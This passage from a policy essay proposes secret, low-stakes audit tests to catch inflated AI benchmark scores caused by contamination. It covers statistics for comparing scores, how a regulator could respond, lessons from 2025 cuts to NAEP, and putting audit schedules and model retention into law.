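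The audit test also has to stay low-stakes, or developers will start to prepare for it too. Developers should not be able to advertise their audit scores, and no audit score should count as a pass. But an audit that never has consequences would be pointless, so the regulator could act only on the gap between the two scores. Developers can close that gap honestly by making their models do as well on unfamiliar questions as on familiar ones, which is what the regulator wants. This would lower the stakes but not remove them, because a dishonest developer could still try to obtain the questions.

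An auditor who finds a large gap between official and audit scores should first test again with a second sealed set of questions. If an auditor compares five developers' models in four areas, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 comparisons will look significant at the 5% level (1 − 0.95²⁰), even if no score is inflated. If the second set confirms the gap, the auditor should check its own questions for errors, and the developer should search its training data for copies of the official questions.

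The regulator could base its decisions on the more worrying of the two scores until somebody finds an innocent explanation for the gap between them. It should not fine a developer for the gap alone, because contamination can happen by accident and a fine would discourage developers from reporting it. If several developers' models show similar gaps, the official questions have probably leaked or become predictable, and the regulator should replace them.

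Recent cuts to NAEP show how easily a government can weaken an audit test. In February 2025, the US Department of Education cancelled a long-running test of 17-year-olds shortly before it was due to begin. The next month it dismissed all but three of the roughly 100 staff at the statistical agency that runs NAEP. In April, NAEP's governing board dropped more than a dozen tests planned up to 2032, according to the Hechinger Report, an education news organisation. The dropped tests included fourth-grade science, twelfth-grade history, writing, and the 2029 round of a series that had tracked achievement since the 1970s.

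The main reading and mathematics tests survived, and federal law requires them every two years. A legislature that wants a lasting audit of AI evaluations should likewise put the schedule into law. It could also fund the audit with a charge on developers that goes straight to the auditor, so the money does not depend on each year's budget.

Missing a year of audit testing would do less permanent damage in AI than in schools. An auditor can test a 2025 model years later if the developer has kept an exact copy, but nobody can go back to test the fourth-graders of 2025. The law should require developers to keep such copies. The auditor would also need questions that were still secret when the later test was run.
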